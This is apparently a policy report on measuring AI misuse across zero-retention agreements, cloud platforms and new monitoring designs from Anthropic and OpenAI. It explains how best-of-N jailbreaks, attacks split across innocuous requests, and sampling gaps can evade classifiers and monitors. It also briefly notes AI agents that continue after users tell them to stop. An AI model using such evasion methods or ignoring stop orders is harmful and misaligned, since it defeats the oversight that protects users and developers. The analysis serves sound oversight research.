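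Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to keep working when a model runs on private hardware. Some watermarks slightly bias the model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the pattern. Special software adds this bias as the model writes, and a local user can switch it off. More durable methods put the mark in the weights, either as a faint pattern in the parameters or as a secret behaviour, such as an odd reply to a prompt that only the developer knows.

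Common changes to a model can also remove these marks. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks for attributing text became undetectable after changes such as further training, merging with another model and quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Quantisation is nearly standard among the servers SentinelLABS scanned, where 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats observed. A user could therefore lose a watermark simply by downloading the version that fits on his graphics card.

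A mark that survived would show which model produced a text or which model a copy descends from. That would help an investigator who already had a phishing email in hand. It wouldn't help to count refusals, because people rarely publish a chatbot's refusal, and a detector can only examine what reaches it. Tse and colleagues judge that provenance techniques make anonymous misuse harder and help trace it afterward, and that marks on AI-generated content are gradually coming into use. Adoption is hard to see for open-weight models themselves. Casper and colleagues went through the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and several image and video generators and found no mention of provenance techniques, but they warn that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

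### Staged release

Staged release, in which a developer hosts a model before publishing the weights, is the only substitute that can directly measure demands relative to exposure. The resulting rate can be too low because it misses people who wait for the download. It can also be too high if the early users include vetted security partners, whose job involves sending many harmful requests and whose demand rate is therefore almost no guide to the public's.

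The same review by Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in any of the reports, including Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5. Z.AI later staged its release of GLM-5.3, which shows that a developer of large open models can do this. Tse and colleagues present that release as an example of managing risk, but they give no count of the refusals or blocks during it.

Some technical designs would extend the counting stage by keeping the developer involved in every request. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and part on the developer's server. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token needs an exchange between the two parts, so the developer could at least measure how much people use the model. The exchanges slow the model down, and Casper and colleagues point to attacks that try to reconstruct the part on the server. Another design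 encrypts the model so that it accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted first. Current systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

Users can't run such a model independently, so it isn't open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues treat these designs as steps toward a full release. A hospital that chose a local model to keep outsiders away from its data would have to rely on a developer's server again.

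### Reports of harmful outputs

When analysts can't see the requests made to a model, they can look for its outputs. The Internet Watch Foundation does this for child sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues cite its work, among other research, for the finding that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic imagery of this kind. The images are evidence of actual misuse, which a scan of system prompts can't provide. This method also covers people who run models offline, but only if their images circulate and someone finds them.

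Such reports count successful attempts. If a model with intact safeguards refuses a request for an abusive image, no image exists and the reports contain no trace of the request. Suppose people make a thousand attempts in a month and the safeguards stop 990. Outcome reports could include at most the ten that succeeded. If the safeguards weakened and stopped only 900, that maximum would rise tenfold, to 100, even though people made the same number of attempts. A rise in reported harmful outputs can therefore come from more attempts, weaker safeguards or better detection, and readers can't separate these causes using the reports alone.

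The approach also works better for some harms than for others. An abusive image is illegal in itself and recognisable when someone finds it. A phishing email looks much the same whether a person, ChatGPT or a local model wrote it, and malware improved with a local model carries no label. Tse and colleagues note that users can strip the labels from an open model's output, which makes harmful text even harder to trace to the model. Even a careful count of images doesn't give the number of offenders or requests, because one person can produce thousands of images in a night and one image can circulate for years.

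## Zero data retention agreements and models sold through cloud platforms

A company that runs a model on its own servers could record every request, but some business customers don't want it to keep any of theirs. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will hold their documents, and a hospital owes similar duties to its patients. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offer such customers zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

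According to *API and data retention* in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company doesn't store prompts or responses "at rest" for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) once the model has answered, although the data passes through its computers' memory. Customers have to request ZDR, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. OpenAI also requires prior approval.

### One harmful request under ZDR

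Suppose an insurer has a ZDR agreement and one of its employees asks the model for working ransomware. The request arrives with a key that identifies the insurer's account. The provider's classifiers still examine the text while it is in memory. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction on its own. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, even when a customer has ZDR for Anthropic's strongest models. If a classifier flags the request as harmful, the provider can block it and return an error or a refusal. The provider then discards the text, with some exceptions.

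Anthropic keeps some data even under a ZDR agreement. It confirms on a help page about these agreements that it retains the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, it may also retain the inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever agreement the customer has. The request for ransomware may therefore stay on file even though the insurer's thousands of ordinary requests about claims letters are not kept.

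OpenAI's terms are stricter about text and less clear about classifier results. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs". ZDR removes customer content from the logs, but OpenAI does not state outright whether the classifier outputs stay. Its August 2026 post suggests that OpenAI learns at least the type of misuse. The planned monitoring system described there would send OpenAI a narrow signal naming the type of activity, which OpenAI calls similar to what its existing safety systems do.

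OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people review it. It has to notify the customer in writing first, so this would help more with a careless customer than with one using the account for crime, who could stop when notified.

### The records that remain

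To include a block in a monthly count, an analyst needs at least the classifier's result, a date and some way to tell accounts apart. Anthropic's help page confirms that Anthropic keeps the classifier's result but gives no retention period. A May 2024 copy of an older Anthropic page, *Data input controls and audit*, gave a retention period of seven years for safety classification scores "for all products". If Anthropic still follows that rule, it keeps the scores five years longer than even flagged text.

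Neither company lists timestamps among the things it keeps under ZDR. Anthropic presumably stores them, since it could hardly enforce a policy with undated results. There is clearer evidence that providers keep account details and usage totals. OpenAI's "system data" category covers account, usage and billing information and by definition excludes customer content, which is all that its ZDR terms restrict. A provider that charges by the token also has to know how many tokens each account used. It therefore still knows the exposure, and can divide the number of blocks by it to get a demand rate for ZDR customers.

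One account can cover many people, however. The insurer's account may serve two thousand employees, or an app with a million users. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, a page for software developers on child sexual abuse material, recommends that customers send a scrambled identifier for the end user with each request. These identifiers would let OpenAI tell whether one person was refused six times or six people were refused once each. OpenAI does not state whether it keeps them under ZDR.

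Some of a ZDR customer's content also falls outside the agreement. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once for later processing, for 29 days, and data from its code execution tool for up to 30. ZDR customers can use these features without getting an error, but those retention rules apply. An employee can also work outside the agreement by accident. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its programming tool, ZDR doesn't cover a session if the developer has signed in with a personal account. So the text of some of a company's requests can be stored while the text of others isn't, even on the same day.

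A developer may never record some demands on a safeguard it supplied. OpenAI offers a moderation service that flags potentially harmful text and images, and customers can use it to screen prompts before any model answers them. OpenAI lists no abuse monitoring retention for that service, with or without ZDR. If the insurer's app uses the service to block harmful prompts, the demand occurs in the insurer's software, and only the insurer is sure to have a record. OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so these customers have a reason to run such a filter.

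### Whether ZDR makes demands uncountable

A provider can count blocks triggered by a single request even if it has promised not to retain the text. The classifier can add one to a running total before the text is discarded, and Anthropic keeps more than a total. Next month, a provider could publish the number of blocked cyberattack requests from its zero data retention (ZDR) customers without changing what it promises them about their text.

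Such a total would still omit refusals that come from a model's training and that no classifier flags. In their retention terms, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes labelling these refusals before discarding the text.

ZDR does more damage to the checks that would make a count trustworthy. If a classifier blocks 1,000 requests for help with malware and 400 of them came from a security company testing its own clients' networks (both figures are invented), someone has to read the requests to discover those false alarms. OpenAI ordinarily can't do this for ZDR customers. Anthropic may be able to, because it has the right to keep flagged text. Neither company can use stored text to estimate how many harmful requests its classifiers missed, because both discard unflagged text.

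A change of definition causes a similar problem. Suppose the industry agreed in 2027 on a common definition of a blocked cyberattack request and wanted to apply it to 2026. If the new definition was narrower, Anthropic could reread whatever flagged text it had kept and drop the cases that no longer qualified, but it could not recover the extra cases that a broader definition would include. A provider that had kept each classifier's scores, and not just the decisions to block, could recount with a different threshold. It could not use those scores to count a kind of harm that the classifier was never built to detect.

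Without stored prompts, misuse spread over many requests is the hardest to count correctly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a classifier blocks 300 of these, the total rises by 300, and nobody can reread the prompts to learn that they were all one attempt. Larger operations, such as espionage and data extortion, may include few requests that look harmful by themselves. Anthropic argues that it can find such operations only by storing prompts and analysing them together, so it requires 30 days of storage for its strongest models.

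That argument is convincing for an attacker who keeps every request innocuous, but weaker for one who keeps triggering the filter, because classifier results alone can reveal a pattern. In July 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, described a system that looks for such patterns. It scores each customer by how often classifiers detect harmful content, how severe that content is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. Microsoft lets some customers with sensitive data opt out of human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate. With the same method, 300 blocked requests from one account in ten minutes would stand out under ZDR, even if nobody could tell what the prompts had in common.

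### Suspected child abuse images

Both OpenAI and Amazon make an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers upload for such material. If the classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under ZDR. OpenAI says the law requires it and other developers to report apparent abuse material.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, where the check for child sexual abuse material covers the images a model produces as well as those it receives. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may block the request, store and review a flagged image solely to determine whether it is abuse material, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house for such reports.

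Demands of this kind leave better records than any other under ZDR, because the provider has the content, a person can correct the classifier, and different companies can report to the same organisation. A count at NCMEC could in principle cover OpenAI's ZDR customers and Bedrock's customers in the same way as everyone else.

The records still don't give a complete count of demands in this category. OpenAI's exception applies only to images, so a written request for abusive material falls under the ordinary ZDR rules. Some events could also be counted twice. OpenAI advises companies that build products on its models to prepare to report abuse material to the authorities themselves. If a company and OpenAI both detect the same upload, NCMEC could receive two reports of it.

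### What Amazon stores on Bedrock

Many companies get access to Claude or GPT models through a cloud platform they already use. The cloud company, rather than the model's developer, may then process their prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, AWS is the data processor on Bedrock, while Anthropic is the data processor on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service. If two insurers used the same Claude model through Amazon, one on each service, different companies would hold the records of their blocked requests.

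What AWS stores on Bedrock depends on the model. As of November 2026, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days. It has no such rule for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so use of that model on Bedrock leaves less evidence than use of the closed models. For Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available line of models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and may have its staff review what the classifiers flag. Eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS retains no data for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses.

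AWS does not share the retained inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic can't reread a blocked prompt from a Bedrock customer. AWS does review flagged prompts, because Anthropic requires it as a condition of access. These reviews could produce a count of the flags that a person confirmed, which would be more useful than a raw count of blocks. AWS's terms don't mention sharing such totals with Anthropic or OpenAI, but they don't rule it out, since the restriction applies to prompts and outputs.

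Anthropic may already receive some information. Its page on its strongest models covers every platform, including Bedrock, and states that "Anthropic's enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic" when a customer has temporary ZDR. Either some signal has to reach Anthropic or its software has to run and act inside Amazon's systems. Neither company explains which. If both companies recorded the same block, they could count it twice, as OpenRouter and its hosts could.

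Customers could count blocks from their own error logs, but they would have to separate them from other errors with the same name. Bedrock returns a ValidationException both when it blocks a suspected abuse image and when a customer's retention setting is too strict for the model the customer tried to use. A company that counted all these errors together could mistake a misconfigured account for a surge in suspected abuse images.

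### How Bedrock's terms changed in 2026

Bedrock's rule against sharing content with model developers has not held for all of 2026. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed within AWS. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on 9 June, customers could use it only if they switched on the provider_data_share setting. According to AWS's documentation from that month, prompts and answers then went to Anthropic and were kept for up to 30 days.

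Customers objected. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. A German user called the requirement a deal breaker. Others asked whether hospitals would need a separate contract with Anthropic before they could send it patient data. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ does not link the withdrawal to the complaints.

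The sharing requirement was gone by the time the next version came out. *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, a hands-on test by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, shows an account moving on 1 September from the June setting to a new one named aws_review. Under the new setting, AWS keeps the prompts and does any human review itself. By November, AWS described provider_data_share as a legacy mode that no longer causes sharing, even for customers who still have it switched on. AWS does not give a reason for the change.

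In June, Anthropic was due to receive the text that triggered a block on Bedrock, but by September only AWS was due to receive it. An analyst counting misuse from Anthropic's stored prompts could see Bedrock's flagged requests disappear between those dates and mistake this for a fall in misuse.

AWS's June terms may also provide for another source of records. If a classifier declined a request to Fable 5, the customer could use a "fallback credit" to send it to Opus 4.8 instead. Amazon would need to track these credits to honour them, and each record would be evidence that a safeguard had acted but wouldn't include the prompt. The credits wouldn't cover every block, because customers could leave them unused. An analyst would also have to allow for the second request, which adds to exposure even though the user has asked for only one thing.

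### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Google Cloud divides the models it sells into three groups, each with its own rules:

- For most of Google's own models, Google may log prompts that its classifiers find suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days, and its staff may read them. Customers that have negotiated a Master Agreement with Google Cloud are exempt from this logging by default.
- For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Under a Master Agreement, no person reviews them.
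- For powerful models from other developers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Exemptions need the developer's approval.

The rules for Gemini 4 Argon include a technique that might recover some of the information lost under ZDR. Google's software turns the text into "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping pieces of a text. Two prompts that share most of their shingles are nearly identical, so a provider that kept only the shingles could probably recognise 300 variations of one jailbreak as a single attempt. It would have more trouble linking the parts of a ransomware project split into an encryption routine and a file-copying tool, because those requests have few words in common. Google doesn't give a separate retention period for the shingles.

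Google and Anthropic contradict each other about who receives the retained text. As of late November 2026, Google says on its page that customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says that retained data from Google's platform stays with Google. Google's statement may be left over from the summer, since it covers only the two June models and matches the requirement that AWS has since dropped. Google also says that it and the model developers run automated tools on the logged data, and Anthropic could perhaps run its tools without taking a copy.

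Google Cloud customers can now choose a second route as well. Anthropic lists a version of the service that it manages itself, which its September documentation did not yet include. Anthropic is the data processor for this version, and the retention policy is the same as for its own interface. A count of blocks on Google Cloud would therefore need figures from both Google and Anthropic, and a rule for telling the two routes apart.

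Microsoft's arrangements also differ by developer. For Claude models on its Foundry platform, Anthropic is the data processor and can hold the records. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft ran its own monitoring under the July 2025 terms. An AI model could check flagged prompts without the monitoring system storing them, and authorised Microsoft employees could review difficult cases. In its description of this process, Microsoft did not mention passing prompts or totals to OpenAI.

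The table compares the main routes. "Not stated" means the provider's retention terms don't establish whether it keeps a record of the event separate from the text.

| Route | Classifier run | Event stored | Content stored | Who could report a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own interface, default terms | Yes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's own interface, ZDR | Yes, on each interaction alone | Not stated | No, except suspected abuse images | OpenAI |
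| Anthropic's own interface, ZDR | Yes | Yes, for an unstated period | Flagged content, for up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Bedrock, Claude models before Fable 5 | AWS may run one | Not stated | No, except suspected abuse images | AWS |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Yes | Not stated | Flagged content, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | Yes | Not stated | All, for up to 30 days | AWS, perhaps Anthropic |
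| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Yes | Not stated | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days; none by default under a Master Agreement | Google |
| Google Cloud (Google-managed), Claude Fable | Yes | Not stated | All, for up to 30 days | Google, perhaps Anthropic |
| Azure, OpenAI's models (July 2025) | Yes | Not stated | Possibly, for human review | Microsoft |

On every route, some company runs a classifier or reserves the right to, so it could keep a count. Only Anthropic states plainly that it keeps the classifier results when a customer has a zero data retention agreement. The others may well do the same, and a regulator or an industry body could find out by asking.

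### The share of traffic under ZDR

The providers' retention terms and announcements don't state what share of enterprise traffic is under zero data retention. OpenAI and Anthropic describe who can apply for it, but not how many customers have it or how many tokens those customers use.

Even a published share of zero data retention (ZDR) agreements would understate how much traffic is processed without its text being stored. Bedrock stores no prompts from a company that uses Opus 4.8 there, and the company doesn't have to ask for ZDR. A bank with a Google Cloud Master Agreement is exempt by default from prompt logging for most Gemini models. The share of each model's tokens whose content nobody keeps would be a more useful figure, but each cloud company would have to calculate it for its own platform.

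The missing text is also unlikely to be a random sample. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Australia, Canada, Japan or several other places outside the United States need approval for ZDR or for a similar arrangement that keeps content out of the abuse logs. Customers who store data in the United States don't need this approval. The prompts that OpenAI can reread probably come disproportionately from American customers and from customers with less sensitive data. An error rate measured on those prompts may be wrong for a Japanese bank, whose employees write in another language and ask about different things.

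The share of a provider's traffic that comes from zero data retention (ZDR) customers is unknown, and it affects checks on the number of blocks more than the number itself. If 40% of a provider's tokens came from ZDR customers (an invented figure), its count of classifier blocks could still cover all of its traffic, but an auditor looking for harmful requests the classifiers missed could examine at most the other 60%.

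## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and OpenAI's alternative

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It would store every prompt and answer for 30 days, even for customers whose agreements ruled out storage for other models. Anthropic argued that providers can detect some misuse only by examining many requests together. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. By late November both Anthropic and OpenAI offered systems that leave the text with the customer and send the developer an alert.

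| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 19 August | OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing |
| 31 August | Anthropic extends its rule to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offers some customers temporary ZDR |
| 22 September | OpenAI starts a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing |
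| 9 November | Anthropic extends its rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 23 November | Anthropic opens Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta |

### What the rule requires

Anthropic applies the rule to "covered models", whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are substantially greater than those of earlier models and make misuse more dangerous. The rule applies on every cloud platform that sells these models. Older Claude models keep their previous terms, so an insurer can divide its account into workspaces with separate settings, using Opus 4.8 under ZDR in one and switching on retention for Fable in another. People on Anthropic's consumer plans noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

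Anthropic says that by default no employee can open a conversation retained under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged the text. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

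The rule restores much of the ability to count demands that ZDR takes away, because Anthropic can reread blocked prompts and run an improved classifier over text that the old one passed. Human reviewers may still be unable to search unflagged text for misuse that the classifiers missed, since Anthropic mentions human review only for flagged text. Any recount of unflagged prompts must also happen within 30 days, so if the industry agreed on a new definition of a demand in December, Anthropic could not apply it to unflagged prompts from September.

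### Misuse that shows only across requests

Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Even a safeguard that stops nearly every attempt is likely to fail at least once. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attack is obvious when all 300 variations are viewed together, but a classifier that checks each one separately has only a slightly odd prompt to judge.

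A long run of blocks can expose this attacker even under ZDR, so stored text matters more when no single request sets off a filter. A thief with a bank employee's stolen access key can send requests that look ordinary one at a time, and only a change in the account's behaviour over days or weeks suggests somebody else is using it. Anthropic reports seeing misuse involving credentials stolen from its business customers.

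AI agents make the problem worse because they can divide up work on their own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic covered in its September threat report. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so a reviewer who read a single session would have found only part of the attack. An agent can also cause harm without a human attacker, for instance by carrying on after its user has told it to stop, and it may do so in a later interaction than the one containing the order.

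OpenAI accepts this reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI concedes that it needs some context over time to detect such risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour across time unless it retains something across time. He thinks the two companies disagree about how much raw text the developer needs in addition to the alerts.

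The argument supports storing text for some period, but not 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic says only "a meaningful period of time". Suppose an attacker asks for one component of a cyberweapon on 1 October and the next on 5 November. Anthropic will have deleted the first request before the second arrives, unless a classifier flagged it. A longer period would catch attackers who wait longer between requests, but it would also reduce customers' privacy further, and Anthropic's explanations of the rule don't show how much each extra week would improve detection.

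### Objections from regulated industries

In a company report quoted by Bloomberg's Rachel Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It added that the rule could threaten its commercial success, especially if competitors did not adopt one too.

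Some of the objections concerned contracts. A bank that lets Anthropic store its prompts has to treat the company as another trusted data vendor. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the bank must then notify all of its customers, update contracts and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data.

Other objections concerned the people who might read a flagged conversation. It could contain privileged legal advice, confidential financial information or a report on a drug's side effects, and many firms operate under rules that limit who may see such material. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the firms' own staff have. According to Help Net Security, the firms objected to the reviewer, not to review itself. They have long monitored their employees for insider threats and wanted help doing the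 same for AI agents.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Anthropic says, more mildly, that customers generally understood the security value of retention but that many found it difficult to use models that came with it.

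Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers on a replacement, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose membership includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks, worked out what such a bank would need. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said the members had tried to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

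Help Net Security describes the whole group as self-selected large buyers. A small clinic or start-up may have no security team to manage the storage and investigate alerts, so a design that suits Wells Fargo could work poorly there.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August. It had no general retention rule to withdraw. It noted that customers had to let the provider keep sensitive content to use some recent frontier models, and promised a design that would let it keep offering ZDR. Under this design, OpenAI's staff would not be able to read a customer's text even after a flag.

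OpenAI's implementation guide for software developers describes the process. According to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, it works as follows:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
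3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is stored, but no copy.
4. If the automated analysis identifies a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it.

So text from some requests still stays in storage for 30 days, although the customer holds it. Convective calls OpenAI's design careful, but warns that most compliance teams picture something else when they read "zero retention".

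The first step may limit what the system can detect. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 requests, the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling policy picks 5% of requests at random (a rate invented for this example). The system would store one of the 20 on average, but it would need at least two to link anything, and the chance of storing two or more is about 26%. OpenAI could reduce this weakness by having the classifier refer even mildly suspicious requests, or by linking requests through other data such as their timing. How well the system finds attacks made of harmless-looking steps therefore depends on settings that customers and outsiders can't easily judge.

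OpenAI has released Private Safety Processing to at least some customers. Convective dates the start of the phased rollout to 22 September. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as a retention setting that requires customer-controlled storage. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September. The documentation cites an appendix of that paper, so OpenAI has evidently produced it, though the documentation gives no date for it. Neither source gives the number of customers using Private Safety Processing. The system does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR.

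OpenAI's terms also let it deny zero data retention (ZDR) to specific customers for particular models, even when it doesn't suspect severe misuse. Under an arrangement called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", it keeps their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and bars human review unless the law requires it. Anthropic's June rule is similar in effect but allows human review.

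### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which drops two parts of the June rule for customers who adopt it. Anthropic would no longer hold their text, and its employees would no longer review what the monitoring flagged. The monitoring continues, and customers must still retain their Fable and Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, in their own cloud accounts and under encryption keys they control. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

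In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable under ZDR for their own internal business applications, though Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement. Letting these customers use models without stored text for up to twelve weeks is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in June that such text was necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may have judged the risk acceptable among companies it knew well, but those are also the kind of companies whose credentials thieves want.

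The public beta opened on 23 November for customers who buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform is still to come. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already evaluated the system in private.

Abdullahi lists several exclusions from the beta, including uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and session data from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Anthropic may still monitor these by other means, since it already stores batch results for 29 days. Still, excluding agent sessions is awkward for a system meant partly to catch agents that exceed their instructions. The beta also excludes workspaces set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so some of the healthcare customers who objected in June may still lack a solution.

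EFS stores more than OpenAI's system does. Customers keep all their prompts and answers for the covered models, so the two halves of an attack should both be available for comparison, even if each looks harmless. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic software that carries out "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. When a scan finds a suspicious pattern, the system creates a report of possible misuse, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. In other industries, the term means a documented argument that a system is safe. The report gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The customer's security team uses the identifiers to find and read the conversations.

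These policy changes would distort any count of cross-request detections over the year. Under the June rule, Anthropic could search the text of all Fable traffic for patterns. It lost that ability for customers with temporary ZDR, then began to regain it as customers joined the beta. The count could fall in the autumn and recover in the winter even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

### Who receives the alert

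When Private Safety Processing identifies a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and severity, so it can count the alerts. OpenAI uses them to decide whether to act against an account.

Anthropic's position was less clear at first. It wrote in September that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". Read literally, that would have left Anthropic with no figure to report. In November Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert, though it can't access the related data. Abdullahi also reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. Neither describes a published total, but Anthropic evidently could produce one for customers who buy from it directly.

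Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages are harder to assess. According to Help Net Security, the cloud provider operates the safeguards on these platforms, and all data stays within its environment. In the remark Metz reports, Turow makes no exception for them. So Anthropic might still receive an alert without content from a Bedrock customer, or only AWS might know about it.

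Sending the developer a copy of the alert matters most when the customer is the attacker. A criminal group could set up a plausible company and enrol it in EFS. If flags went only to the customer, only the group would learn that the monitoring had caught it. But when a key is stolen, the customer is the right party to warn, because its staff can tell whether the employee was at work that night.

An Anthropic case and an OpenAI alert may also cover different numbers of interactions. One Safety Case can list several transcripts, so a best-of-N attack could produce 299 blocks by the real-time classifier but only one case. Cases are therefore a better guide than raw blocks to the number of separate attacks, but adding cases to blocks would count the same attack twice. OpenAI's announcement and retention terms don't explain how many interactions one alert covers. Until both companies publish how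 they group interactions, a combined total would be unreliable.

### One hundred flags under each design

Suppose a bank uses both companies' models, and in one month each monitoring system raises 100 flags. The bank's security staff read the flagged conversations and find, for each system, 30 cases of misuse and 70 false alarms, mostly from the bank's own specialists testing its defences. These figures are invented.

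OpenAI receives 100 alerts. It could report that total, perhaps as 80 for cyberattacks and 20 for biological weapons, but it could not tell from the alerts that 70 were false. If OpenAI restricted the bank's access over 25 of the false alarms, the bank could appeal and share the relevant conversations, and OpenAI might then correct its total to 75. The other 45 would have no consequences for the bank, so it would have little reason to contest them and they would probably stay in the count.

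Anthropic also receives 100 alerts if the bank buys Claude from it directly. Abdullahi describes a further step, in which the customer reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic within seven calendar days. If the bank reported on every case, Anthropic could publish both the 100 flags and the 30 that the customer confirmed. This is the main advantage of Anthropic's design for a demand count, because corrections would arrive routinely and not only when a customer appealed.

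Anthropic would still have to take the bank's word for the 30. A bank that feared losing access, or that didn't want a supplier to know about a rogue trader, would have a motive to call real misuse a false alarm. An overworked security team might also close cases without reading them carefully.

| Design | Who could report 100 flags | Who could verify them against the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule, Claude bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
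| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | OpenAI and the bank | The bank, or OpenAI for conversations the bank shares |
| EFS, Claude bought directly | Anthropic and the bank | The bank |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | The bank and presumably the cloud provider; perhaps Anthropic | The bank |

The June rule is the only one of the four arrangements under which the developer could check its own count. Regulated customers objected to the access this required, so the developers gave up verification to keep them. Gogia describes OpenAI's version as the customer holding the case while the vendor holds the alert.

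An outside auditor could close part of the gap by visiting the bank and comparing a sample of its verdicts with the stored conversations. The bank would have to agree, and the auditor would have to come often, because both systems are built around 30 days of storage. An auditor who arrived in December to check September's flags might find the text deleted.

### What the companies have not disclosed

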